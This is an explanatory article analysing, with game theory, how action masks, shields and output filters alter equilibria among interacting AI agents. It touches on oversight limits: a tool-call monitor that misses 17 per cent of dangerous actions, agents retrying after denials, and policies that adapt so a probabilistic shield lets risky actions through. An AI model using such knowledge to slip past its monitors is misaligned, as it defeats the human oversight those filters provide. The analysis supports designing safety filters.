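# Whether action masks and output filters change equilibria when AI agents interact with other agents

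## What does an action mask or output filter do to a game?

An action mask sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero before an AI agent chooses. An output filter runs after the agent has chosen, and blocks or replaces a forbidden action or message. Developers use both to keep agents from doing harm, but mostly analyse them for a single agent in an environment that does not adapt to it. Many agents now deal with other agents, which may change their behaviour once they learn what a filtered agent can no longer do. We can work out when their behaviour changes, and in which direction, using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do.

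### Players, payoffs and equilibria

A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how good each combination of actions is for each player. The table shows Bach or Stravinsky, a standard example that Bowling and Veloso (2004) use in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*. Two players want to go to a concert together but disagree about which one. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

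| | Column: Bach | Column: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

A best response is an action that earns a player the most, given what the others do. If the column player goes to Bach, the row player's best response is Bach. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Both players going to Bach is one Nash equilibrium, and both going to Stravinsky is another.

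The third equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where players choose at random with fixed probabilities. The row player goes to Bach with probability 2/3. The column player then expects 2/3 × 1 from Bach and 1/3 × 2 from Stravinsky, which are equal, so it is indifferent between them. Likewise, the row player is indifferent when the column player goes to Stravinsky with probability 2/3. Each player expects 2/3, less than the 1 it would get if both went to the other player's preferred concert. The payoffs alone don't determine which of the three equilibria the players will reach, and the process that does is called equilibrium selection.

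### How the blocking works

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Its policy gives each action a probability in each situation. The policy is usually a neural network that scores every action, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, so that every action keeps some chance and higher-scored actions get more. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2022) explain that a mask replaces the score of each forbidden action with a large negative number, such as minus one hundred million, before the softmax is applied. In their example, four actions with equal scores each start with a probability of 0.25. When the third is masked, its probability falls to practically zero and the other three rise to 0.33.

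Masks of this kind began as a convenient way to exclude illegal moves. The full action list for the video game Dota 2 has 1,837,080 entries, most of which are illegal at any given moment. A safety mask applies the same arithmetic to legal moves. Unlike excluding illegal moves, this can affect opponents' plans, because they may have expected those moves to be available.

A shield is a mask or filter that engineers derive from a formal safety specification. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues write the specification in temporal logic, a language for requirements that hold over time. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Its inlet valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because the tank might overflow before the valve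 could close again. An algorithm finds such limits in advance by solving a two-player game between the controller and an environment that may do anything a rough model of it permits. The shield then allows only actions that leave the controller able to avoid every unsafe state.

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before or after the agent's choice. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions, which makes it an action mask. A post-posed shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it with a safe one if it is unsafe, which makes it an output filter. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show how to convert one into the other. Turning a filter into a mask only requires listing the choices the filter would leave unchanged, while the reverse requires a rule for what replaces a disallowed choice.

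Agents built on language models rarely choose from a short list of actions that could be masked. They write text, including tool calls, which are structured requests to run a command or change a file, so the check comes after the agent proposes an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which a second model inspects a coding agent's riskier tool calls before they run. The second model sees the user's messages and the tool calls but not the agent's reasoning, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve a call. After a denial, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer route. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and brings in a human. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, this filter now runs by default on four of the company's subscription plans.

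OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes checks that validate or redact an agent's final message, checks on the arguments of a tool call, and approvals that pause the run until a person decides. In OpenAI's guardrails library, a forbidden tool call fails and the agent continues, explaining the problem to the user, unless developers choose to halt the run instead. The default action, meaning whatever happens in place of the blocked one, can be a refusal, a retry, a pause or a halt. Another agent waiting for an answer may have reason to respond differently to each.

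### Deleting, replacing or discouraging an action

The simplest way to model a filter is to delete the blocked action from the game. Suppose a mask takes Stravinsky away from the row player, leaving only the top two of the game's four cells. The column player's best response to Bach is Bach, so only one of the original three equilibria remains, the one where both players choose Bach. If both players had been choosing Stravinsky, the column player would now switch to Bach too, even though the mask doesn't restrict it.

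Some output filters also effectively delete actions. If a filter rejects a proposal and the agent draws again from the same policy until something passes, the final probabilities are the old ones rescaled over the allowed actions, as Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) show in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*. A mask produces the same probabilities. This equivalence fails if the agent reads the reason for a denial and changes its plan, or if it runs out of retries.

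Other filters replace the blocked action with a default one. Bowling and Veloso discuss the equivalent problem for a robot with a motor that no longer responds. A model of the robot can either remove the broken action or keep it and give it the same effect as doing nothing. If doing nothing was already an option, both models have the same equilibrium behaviour. The second model has two names for the same move, and how the robot divides probability between them doesn't change the results or payoffs.

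This equivalence holds for equilibria but not for a fixed policy. Huang and Ontañón's example has four actions, each with probability 0.25. Masking the third action would raise each of the others to 0.33. A filter that replaces the third action with the first would raise the first to 0.5 and leave the second and fourth at 0.25. If the agent does not adapt, its opponent would therefore face a different mixture under the mask than under the filter.

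A filter that replaces a blocked action with a default adds an action to the game if that default was not available before. Suppose staying at home was never an option in Bach or Stravinsky, and a filter now turns every attempt by the row player to attend Stravinsky into staying at home. Let the row player get 0.5 at home, whatever the column player does, and let the column player, if alone, get 0.5 from Stravinsky and nothing from Bach. Both at Bach is still an equilibrium. But the row player at home and the column player alone at Stravinsky is now an equilibrium too, because either player would drop from 0.5 to 0 by switching to Bach. This second equilibrium would not exist if the filter had only deleted the row player's option to attend Stravinsky. A designer who specifies only which actions to block, and not the default, has therefore left part of the game unspecified.

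The third model keeps the action but makes it less likely. Yang and colleagues do this with a probabilistic shield, for cases where nobody knows for certain whether an action is safe. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the original policy gives action a in situation s, and P(safe|s,a) for the estimated chance that the action is safe there. The new probability is

$$\pi^{+}(a\mid s)=\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\;\pi(a\mid s)}{P_{\pi}(\text{safe}\mid s)},\qquad P_{\pi}(\text{safe}\mid s)=\sum_{a'}P(\text{safe}\mid s,a')\,\pi(a'\mid s).$$

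The denominator is the policy's overall chance of taking a safe action. Actions safer than that average gain probability, and less safe ones lose it. If every action is either certainly safe or certainly unsafe, the formula reduces to a mask. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) restates the formula unchanged.

In a driving example from Yang and colleagues, a car's policy accelerates with probability 0.5. There is an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating into an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9, so accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. To simplify their example, suppose the car otherwise brakes and braking is always safe. The policy is then safe with probability 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 = 0.64, and the new probability of accelerating is 0.14/0.64, or about 0.22.

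A change of this size can be enough to alter another player's best response. In the mixed equilibrium of Bach or Stravinsky, the row player goes to Bach with probability 2/3 and to Stravinsky with probability 1/3, which leaves the column player indifferent. If a shield rates the row player's trip to Stravinsky as 50 per cent safe, those probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2. The column player then expects 0.8 from Bach and 0.4 from Stravinsky, so its only best response is to go to Bach every time.

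That calculation holds the row player's original policy fixed. If the row player can adjust its policy to the shield, and no action has a safety estimate of exactly zero, it can still play any mixture it wants by proposing one that the shield will turn into it. All the equilibria of the full game therefore survive. For example, if a policy proposes a single action with certainty, its overall chance of safety equals that action's own, the two cancel, and the action goes ahead with probability 1 however dangerous it is. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that training through the shield alone may still encourage policies that are rewarding and unsafe, so they add a penalty to the training objective that grows as the shielded policy becomes less safe. The penalty changes the payoffs but leaves the set of actions as it was.

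A leaky output filter can instead limit how often an agent carries out a forbidden action. Anthropic reports that its filter let through 17 per cent of 52 real dangerous actions, a small sample, and wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Suppose each attempt at a forbidden action passes with a fixed probability of 0.17 and otherwise produces the default. Then even an agent that attempts the action every time carries it out only 17 per cent of the time, unless it gets to retry.

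### Whether an equilibrium still exists

Bowling and Veloso asked whether a game with limited agents has any equilibrium. This matters because many learning programs keep adjusting towards a best response. When such programs play each other, they can settle only at an equilibrium, so they never settle if the game has none.

If a mask or filter deletes or replaces actions in a finite game, the resulting game still has at least one equilibrium, as long as each player keeps at least one action. Bowling and Veloso call the game as written the explicit game, and the game that describes an agent's real options the implicit game. An agent with a broken actuator may play poorly in the explicit game and yet optimally in the implicit one. Each action in the implicit game corresponds to an action in the explicit game or to a fixed lottery over such actions. The definition therefore also covers a leaky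 filter, where attempting the forbidden action leads to a lottery between that action and the default. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise, and a game with some actions deleted is still finite. His result also applies when a filter adds a new default action, though that game falls outside the definition of an implicit game.

Any equilibrium of the full game that never uses the blocked actions remains an equilibrium when those actions are removed, because players have fewer ways to deviate from it. Removing actions can also create new equilibria.

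Limiting the probabilities an agent can give its actions, rather than the list of actions itself, can leave a game with no equilibrium. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, for example, the only equilibrium requires both players to randomise. If neither is allowed to, then in each of the nine combinations of moves, at least one player would do better by switching.

The missing property is convexity. A set of strategies is convex if every blend of two allowed strategies is also allowed. In a one-round game, a player's expected payoff is a weighted average over its own actions, so if two strategies are equally good responses, every blend of them is equally good. Because those blends are allowed, a small change in the opponent's play does not force a player to jump from one best response to another. Under these conditions, a fixed-point theorem guarantees a combination of strategies in which everyone is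 playing a best response. Bowling and Veloso prove that one-round games still have an equilibrium under any convex limit, even if the limit rules out the original equilibrium. For example, if one player in Rock-Paper-Scissors must play Paper exactly half the time, its equilibrium strategy is to play Rock with probability 1/3 and Scissors with probability 1/6. Its opponent never plays Rock and earns an average of 1/6 per round, compared with 0 in the unrestricted game.

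In games with several states, convexity does not guarantee an equilibrium. Bowling and Veloso construct a game in which a player chooses left or right, usually moves to the matching one of two further states, and then chooses left or right again. The players must use the same probabilities in every state, as a robot would if its sensors could not tell the states apart. This restriction is convex, but the same probability affects both where the player lands and what it does there, so the payoff is no longer a simple weighted average. Against an opponent who randomises evenly, always-left and always-right are both best responses, and any mix of the two does worse. The player's best response therefore has to jump from one to the other, and the game has no equilibrium.

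Ordinary masks avoid the problem because they forbid actions state by state and leave the agent free to set its probabilities in each state independently. Bowling and Veloso prove that an equilibrium exists under limits of this kind whenever players discount future payoffs by a factor below 1 per round. If all players share the same payoffs, an equilibrium exists under almost any limit, because the best combination of strategies still open to them is an equilibrium.

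A cap on total risk ties an agent's action probabilities in one state to those in another. The guarantee that an equilibrium exists under state-by-state limits does not cover such a cap, though an equilibrium may well exist anyway. Heck and colleagues give an example in which the chance of a bad outcome must stay at or below 50 per cent, so the agent may take the risky action in one of two branches but not in both. A shield has information only about the branch that has come up, and Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can always enforce a cap of this kind while leaving every safe policy unchanged. In their example, the designer must decide beforehand which branch to restrict, and that choice may matter to other agents.

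### The other agents' response

Alshiekh and colleagues assume that the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and the agent's action. Other agents fit that description only as long as their behaviour stays fixed. The safety guarantee may still hold when they adapt, because the shield guards against everything the model of the environment permits, and a broad enough model could include anything the other agents might do. Such a model would not predict which of those things they will do.

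The result for probabilistic shields has a similar gap. Yang and colleagues prove that a shielded policy is at least as safe as the original in every state, but this doesn't establish how often the agent reaches dangerous states. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each of several agents its own shield and prove the same kind of state-by-state guarantee. In their experiments, the shields also affected which equilibrium the agents learned, and shielded agents influenced partners that had no shield. An analysis that treats the partners as a fixed part of the environment would miss these effects because it doesn't model how the partners respond.

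## When does removing an action leave the equilibria unchanged?

A mask doesn't change the payoffs of the remaining actions, but it can change the equilibria, because an equilibrium also depends on the actions players could take but don't. The results in this section apply to masks and filters that only delete an action. A filter that substitutes a new default also adds an action, so its effect on the equilibria needs a separate check.

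### Which equilibria survive, disappear and appear

Suppose a mask removes one action, b, from one agent. Checking deviations to single actions is enough to test whether a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, because a mixture earns an average of what its actions earn. The restricted game, which is the full game without b, has the same payoffs and one fewer possible deviation.

When an action b is removed, equilibria that never use b remain, but any that give it positive probability disappear because the agent can no longer play it. A set of strategies that was not an equilibrium becomes one if it does not use b and every profitable deviation from it did.

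The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the last two effects together. In the version in *A Primer on Strategic Games* (Apt, 2011), two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The only equilibrium is for both to defect. Masking defection for the first player removes that equilibrium and creates a new one, in which the first player cooperates and the second defects. This outcome was not an equilibrium in the full game only because the first player could switch to defecting and get 1 instead of 0.

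Removing b therefore leaves the equilibria unchanged if no equilibrium of the full game uses b and b is not a profitable deviation from any equilibrium of the restricted game. Checking this directly means finding the equilibria of both games. A designer can instead check for dominance, which requires only the masked agent's payoffs.

### Strictly dominated actions

An action a is strictly dominated if some other strategy of the same player, possibly a mixture, earns more whatever the others do. If the mixture gives some weight to a, dropping that weight and rescaling the rest produces a mixture that earns even more. So there is always a dominating mixture, m, that gives a no weight.

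In a finite game, deleting a strictly dominated action leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. If a mixture m of a player's other actions strictly dominates action a, no Nash equilibrium uses a, because the player could earn more by moving a's probability to m. Every equilibrium of the full game therefore survives the deletion of a. The deletion also creates no new equilibria. If a were a profitable deviation from an equilibrium of the restricted game, m would be even more profitable, and so would at least one of the actions in m. But the restricted game still contains that action, which contradicts the assumption that the player had no profitable deviation there.

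The result extends to correlated equilibria. Here a mediator draws a combination of actions from a probability distribution p and privately recommends to each player its own part. Brandl (2026), in *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, states the condition for equilibrium. For each player i, each recommended action aᵢ and each alternative bᵢ,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i,a_{-i})\,\bigl[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})-u_i(b_i,a_{-i})\bigr]\;\ge\;0,$$

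where a₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions and uᵢ for player i's payoff. In words, a player who has seen its recommendation can't expect to gain by doing something else. Now let the recommended action be the dominated one. Multiply the inequality for each alternative by that alternative's weight in m, and add up the results. The sum compares the dominated action with m, so every term in square brackets is negative, and the inequality can hold only if p never recommends the dominated action. No new correlated equilibrium appears either, by the same argument as before: a player who would gain by switching from its recommendation to a would gain more by switching to some action in m.

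The result fails for coarse correlated equilibria, where players only compare following every recommendation with committing in advance to one fixed action. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Gibson, 2013) gives an example in which the row player has three actions, with payoffs of (1, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 1) against the column player's two actions. The second action strictly dominates the third. The column player always gets zero. The mediator recommends the first action with the first column half the time, the second action with the second column a quarter of the time, and the third action with the second column a quarter of the time. The row player gets 1.25 on average by following the recommendations and only 1 from the best fixed action, so it has no reason to deviate, even though the recommendations include a strictly dominated action. Masking that action removes this coarse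 equilibrium. Many learning algorithms guarantee only a coarse correlated equilibrium, so the exception matters somewhat in practice.

Finding strictly dominated actions takes more than comparing them in pairs. In an example from Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, the row player's payoffs are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **First action** | 4 | 0 |
| **Second action** | 0 | 4 |
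| **Third action** | 1 | 1 |

An even mix of the first two actions strictly dominates the third, because the mix yields 2 in both columns and the third action yields 1. Neither of the first two actions dominates the third on its own, because each yields 0 in one column.

A linear program finds such mixtures. For each action a under test, it looks for weights m(b) on the other actions that beat a by the largest possible margin ε in every column c:

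$$\max_{m,\,\varepsilon}\ \varepsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{b\neq a} m(b)\,u(b,c)\;\ge\;u(a,c)+\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } c,\qquad \sum_{b\neq a} m(b)=1,\quad m(b)\ge 0.$$

The action is strictly dominated exactly when the largest feasible ε is above zero. In the example, if the first action has weight w, the constraints are 4w ≥ 1 + ε and 4(1 − w) ≥ 1 + ε. The largest ε is 1, at w = 1/2, but any weight strictly between 1/4 and 3/4 is enough to show dominance.

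With several opponents, each column stands for one combination of their actions. The program has one constraint per combination, so it is practical only when the number of combinations is manageable.

*Iterated Elimination of Dominated Mixed Strategies* (2026) points out that a mixture can also be dominated when none of its actions is. If the third action had a payoff of 3 in both columns, it would dominate the even mix of the first two actions but neither of them alone. A mask could remove that mixture only by removing an action that is sometimes the best one available.

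### Weakly dominated actions

An action is weakly dominated if some other strategy, pure or mixed, never earns less and sometimes earns more. Deleting such an action cannot create an equilibrium. If the deleted action were a profitable deviation from an equilibrium of the restricted game, the strategy that dominates it would be at least as profitable, and the restricted game still allows that strategy.

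The other half of the earlier proof fails for weakly dominated actions, because a player may be willing to use one in equilibrium when the others' choices make it earn as much as the alternative. The market entry game is the standard example. A firm decides whether to enter a market, and an incumbent can respond with a price war or accommodate the newcomer. The entrant's payoff is listed first.

| | Incumbent: Fight | Incumbent: Accommodate |
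|---|---|---|
| **Entrant: In** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| **Entrant: Out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

Accommodate weakly dominates Fight because the incumbent's payoff is the same under both if the entrant stays out, and higher by 2 under Accommodate if it enters. In one equilibrium, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates. In another, the entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight. The threat need not be certain. If the incumbent would fight with probability f, the entrant expects 1 − 2f from entering, so staying out is a best response whenever f is at least 1/2. Masking Fight removes every equilibrium in which the entrant stays out and leaves only the one with entry. If the entrant was already entering, the incumbent accommodates as before, but an entrant that had been staying out now enters.

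Subgame perfection rules out the incumbent's threat to fight even without a mask. A subgame is the part of a game that remains after some sequence of moves, and a subgame-perfect equilibrium must be an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Once the entrant is in, fighting earns the incumbent −1 and accommodating earns it 1, so fighting is not a best response and the equilibrium that depends on it is not subgame perfect.

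Trembling-hand perfection, which requires strategies to remain best responses when other players make rare mistakes, leads to the same conclusion. If the entrant enters by accident once in a hundred games, a commitment to fight lowers the incumbent's average payoff by 0.02 per game. Garrido-Merchán compares these mistakes to the random exploration of a learning agent.

Masking Fight changes nothing if play is subgame-perfect. But if the entrant has been staying out because it believes the threat to fight, the mask changes its behaviour.

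A finite game can lose every equilibrium in which nobody randomises this way, but it always keeps at least one equilibrium, because the restricted game has one that is also an equilibrium of the full game. Apt adds a third action, Edge, to Matching Pennies, where one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If either player chooses Edge, both get −1. Edge is weakly dominated for both players, yet both choosing Edge is the only equilibrium without randomisation. Deleting it leaves ordinary Matching Pennies, where two agents with deterministic policies have no equilibrium.

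### Deleting several actions

For strictly dominated actions in a finite game, the order of deletion doesn't matter, and every sequence ends with the same set of actions. For weakly dominated actions it can matter a great deal. Consider this game:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

M weakly dominates both T and B. If T is deleted first, R weakly dominates L for the column player, because the two give the same payoff against M and R gives a higher one against B. Deleting L then leaves payoffs of (2, 1). If B is deleted first, L weakly dominates R, and deleting R leaves payoffs of (1, 1). If T and B are deleted together, the column player is indifferent between L and R, and both outcomes remain possible. These outcomes were all equilibria of the full game, so each sequence keeps some of the original equilibria and discards others.

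In this example the column player is indifferent between L and R when the row player chooses M, but the row player is not, since it gets 1 or 2 depending on the column player's choice. *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures* studies a narrower relation, nice weak dominance, that excludes such cases. It requires that whenever the player choosing between the two actions is indifferent, every other player is too. In finite games, every order of elimination then leads to the same final game, apart from duplicate actions and the names of actions. Elimination can still remove equilibria, as it does in the entry game, which meets the condition because both firms are indifferent between Fight and Accommodate when the entrant stays out.

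Iterated deletion removes the dominated actions, then removes any that have become dominated in the smaller game, and repeats. Apt illustrates it with two vendors choosing among locations in a row, where one customer lives at each location and buys from the nearer vendor. With eleven locations, the second always beats the first and the tenth always beats the eleventh, so both ends are removed. The same argument then applies to the new ends. After five rounds only the middle location is left, and the unique equilibrium is for both vendors to choose it.

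Predicting that real players will behave this way requires assuming a lot about what they know. A player can carry out the first round using its own payoffs. In the second, it must believe that the others won't choose dominated actions, and in the third, that the others believe the same of everyone else. According to *Iterated Elimination of Dominated Mixed Strategies*, an action survives m rounds exactly when a rational player could choose it while holding m − 1 levels of such beliefs. The vendors therefore need four levels of belief to reach the middle. Garrido-Merchán notes that a learning agent can discover candidates for elimination in the first round from its own rewards, but that later rounds depend on how other agents reason.

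The deletions preserve the equilibria even without these beliefs, because the earlier proof applies to each round separately. But they must be carried out in sequence, for every player involved. A designer who controls only one agent may be unable to do that, as the following game shows.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Y** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Z** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Y strictly dominates X. With X gone, L strictly dominates R, and with R gone, Z strictly dominates Y, so the only equilibrium is Z with L. Although Y is not part of that equilibrium, masking only Y adds a second one, X with R. From there, the row player would get 0 instead of 1 by moving to Z, and the column player would get 0 instead of 1 by moving to L. In the full game, the row player would have moved to Y and earned 2. X was eliminated because Y dominated it, and R could be eliminated only after X was.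 Masking X as well would remove the new equilibrium.

Removing an action can therefore change the set of equilibria even if no equilibrium uses that action. *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) mentions earlier work on "mistake" actions, which no Nash equilibrium uses but which are not dominated. Removing a mistake action keeps all the old equilibria but may add new ones, as removing Y does.

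In infinite games, removing strictly dominated actions can create an equilibrium. Suppose each player names a whole number and receives that number as its payoff. Every choice is strictly dominated by a larger one, so the game has no equilibrium. Deleting every number except 0 removes only dominated actions, but now everyone naming 0 is an equilibrium. The earlier proof doesn't apply because it assumes the dominating actions remain, and this deletion removes them too.

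Crescenzi (2026), in *Nested Removal of Strictly Dominated Strategies in Infinite Games*, gives an example with a single player who picks a number strictly between 0 and 1 and receives that number as a payoff. Deleting everything above 1/2 and then everything below it leaves only 1/2, even though larger numbers give a higher payoff. A different sequence of deletions could leave any other single number, or none at all. Crescenzi proves that this kind of error can't occur if each dominated action has a dominating action that is itself undominated. This condition holds in all finite games, and in games where each player's set of strategies is compact, such as a range of bids that includes its endpoints, and payoffs never drop suddenly in the limit. When a mask removes a single action, leaving the dominating action available is enough to keep the equilibria unchanged.

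### Dominated actions in sequential games

A mask usually applies to one situation at a time, whereas a strategy in a game with several moves is a plan for every situation. In the entry game, Fight is strictly worse than Accommodate once the entrant is in, but the plan to fight is only weakly dominated because it does equally well if the entrant stays out. Masking an action can therefore remove a Nash equilibrium even if the action is strictly dominated at the point where an agent would use it.

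Gibson calls an action strictly dominated if some other strategy does better from that point on, whatever the opponents do, provided their play reaches that point. He proves that any strategy that reaches the point and uses the action there is weakly dominated. His example is Kuhn poker, in which two players each put in one chip, get one card from a deck of Jack, Queen and King, and may bet one more chip. When the second player faces a bet, calling with the Jack is strictly dominated, since the Jack always loses. Folding the King is also strictly dominated. A strategy that includes either mistake is only weakly dominated, because the first player may never bet.

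The loss of equilibria matters less if the designer expects subgame-perfect play. When players observe all earlier moves, the proof for strictly dominated actions applies within each subgame, so masking an action that is strictly dominated at its own decision point does not change the subgame-perfect equilibria. Strictly dominated plans are harder to mask. Gibson gives a game in which whole plans are strictly dominated although none of their individual actions is even weakly dominated. A mask that works on one situation at a time could block those plans only by removing useful actions.

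Gibson also tested how much a player gains by avoiding dominated actions. In Kuhn poker, it is a mistake for the second player to call with the Jack or fold the King. Once the second player avoids both, betting with the Queen becomes a mistake for the first player, because the bet can only win when the opponent would have lost anyway. Gibson entered a player that avoided these three mistakes and otherwise acted at random, in effect a random player with a mask, in a six-player tournament. It earned an average of 43 thousandths of a chip per game, while a fully random player lost 174 thousandths and three equilibrium strategies earned 33 to 36. The result comes from one very small game, but it shows that a mask can greatly improve an agent that does not already avoid dominated actions.

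For larger games, Ganzfried gives a test that runs in time polynomial in the size of the game. The test compares what the player can guarantee itself by avoiding the action with the best it could get by taking it. If the guarantee is higher, the action is strictly dominated. The test covers two-player games in which the players never forget what they knew and see each other's actions, but not each other's private information, such as cards. He leaves open how hard the problem is without these assumptions.

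He applied it to two-player Texas Hold'em in which players may only fold or bet everything, a common rule when stacks are short. Each player can be dealt any of 169 strategically different hands. The table shows how many hands still required a decision after repeated deletion, with stacks measured in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets).

| Stack size | Rounds that removed actions | Hands left, first player | Hands left, second player |
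|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 84 | 70 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A cruder test removes an action only if every possible result of another action beats every possible result of that one. With stacks of 8 big blinds, this test removes nothing. It keeps even the option of folding a pair of aces, because folding costs the first player $100 for certain, while betting everything could lose $1,600. When chance is involved, dominance compares average results, and betting everything on the aces does far better than folding them.

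Some of these deletions may remove Nash equilibria, for the same reason as in the entry game. This doesn't affect what either player can expect to win in two-player poker, because the game is zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss). All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same payoffs, and at least one equilibrium survives the deletions. But interactions between AI agents are rarely zero-sum, and in the entry game losing an equilibrium cuts the incumbent's payoff from 2 to 1.

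### Is strict dominance the only licence for masking?

Garrido-Merchán writes that strict dominance is the formal licence for action masking, and "the only licence there is". The claim holds for a designer who knows the masked agent's payoffs but not those of the agent it deals with. In any two-player game, an action that is not strictly dominated is a best response to some strategy of the other player, possibly a mixed one. *Computing the Equilibria of Bimatrix Games using Dominance Heuristics* gives a linear program that finds such a strategy. If the other player gets the same payoff whatever happens, it is willing to play that strategy, so the strategy and the action form an equilibrium, and masking the action destroys it. Unless the designer can rule out such payoffs, only strict dominance guarantees that the mask is harmless.

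A designer who knows the other player's payoffs can safely use more masks. Masking a weakly dominated action doesn't always change the set of equilibria, though Garrido-Merchán says it does. Suppose the entrant's payoff from staying out of the market is −2 instead of 0. It then enters even if it expects a fight, and the incumbent accommodates. Fight is still only weakly dominated, but no equilibrium uses it, so masking it changes nothing. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games* (Govindan and Wilson, 2025) describes the same situation in reverse, calling a weakly dominated strategy "weakly irrelevant" if adding it leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged.

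Removing an action can leave the equilibria unchanged even if the action is undominated. In the game with rows X, Y and Z, suppose the column player's payoff from X with R is −1 instead of 1. Y is still undominated because it is the best response to R. But L is now better than R against every row, so the column player always chooses L, and Z with L is the only equilibrium with or without the mask.

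Some deletions are safe only for certain kinds of equilibrium. Apt gives this game:

| | Column: X | Column: Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: B** | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Row: C** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |

C is not dominated, but it is never the best response to a definite choice by the column player. Apt states that deleting such actions from a finite game preserves all equilibria in which nobody randomises, and here A with X survives. But equilibria with randomisation can be lost. If the column player mixes evenly, A, B and C each give the row player a payoff of 1, and the column player is indifferent as long as the row player chooses C half the time. These strategies form an equilibrium of the full game, and deleting C removes it.

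The general guarantee probably covers few of the actions that safety filters are built to stop. A filter is most needed when the action it blocks would be the agent's best choice, and an action that is ever the best choice is not strictly dominated. The guarantee better fits filters that catch errors, such as one that stops a coding agent from deleting files it still needs. Even for these filters, the designer has to test for dominance in the game the agents are actually playing, because an action that is dominated in a single round may be useful as a punishment when the same agents meet again.

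## Why can removing a dominated action still change what agents do?

Deleting a strictly dominated action from a finite game leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. But many games have several equilibria, and this result doesn't determine which one the agents will reach. Agents that are still learning may choose a dominated action for a while, or expect others to choose it, so adapting to that action can be worthwhile. A mask that removes the action also removes the reason to adapt to it, and the agents may settle on a different equilibrium.

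### A mask that moves both agents

Two agents choose at the same time among actions A, B and X. The game is symmetric, and the table shows what an agent earns from its own action (row) against each action of the other agent (column).

| | Other: A | Other: B | Other: X |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| **B** | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| **X** | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A and B both strictly dominate X. With or without X, the game has three equilibria: both agents choose A, both choose B, or each chooses A with probability 7/8 and B with probability 1/8.

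In fictitious play, a simple model of learning, each agent assumes the other plays a fixed mixture of actions, estimates that mixture from past choices, and best responds to it. Suppose both agents start with equal weight on all three actions, as if they had seen each one once. A then has an expected payoff of 19/3 (about 6.3), against 5 for B and −1 for X, so both agents choose A. Each then becomes more confident that the other will choose A again, so both keep choosing it and earn 9 each.

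If a mask removes X for both agents before they start, each starts out believing the other is equally likely to choose A or B. The expected payoff is then 4.5 for A and 7.5 for B, so both agents choose B and stay there. Each earns 7 per round, which is 2 less than without the mask, even though neither would ever have chosen X.

To see why, write a, b and x for the probabilities an agent assigns to the other's three actions. A is the better choice when 9a + 10x is more than 8a + 7b, which simplifies to

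$$a+10x>7b.$$

A unit of probability on X therefore counts ten times as much in favour of A as a unit on A itself. Without X, an agent must be more than 7/8 sure that the other will choose A before it prefers A. With X available, an agent that thinks the other is equally likely to choose A or B prefers A if it puts the probability of X above 3/13, or about 23 per cent.

Masking only one agent can change what both agents do. Suppose the second agent knows that the first can't choose X, while the first still gives equal weight to all three of the second agent's actions. In the first round, the masked agent chooses A and the other chooses B, so they earn 0 and 8. Seeing B once raises its weight to two out of four for the masked agent, which makes B that agent's best response too. Both choose B from the second round on. If the second agent had not known about the mask, both would have chosen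 A from the start.

The effect of a mask can also depend on when in training it is introduced. Suppose the agents have been playing A when a mask removes X for both, and they drop the weight they had given to X. After five rounds of A, each has a weight of 6 on A and 1 on B. A's share is 6/7, just below the 7/8 that A now requires, so both switch to B. After seven rounds, the weights are 8 and 1, which gives A a share of 8/9, so both stay at A.

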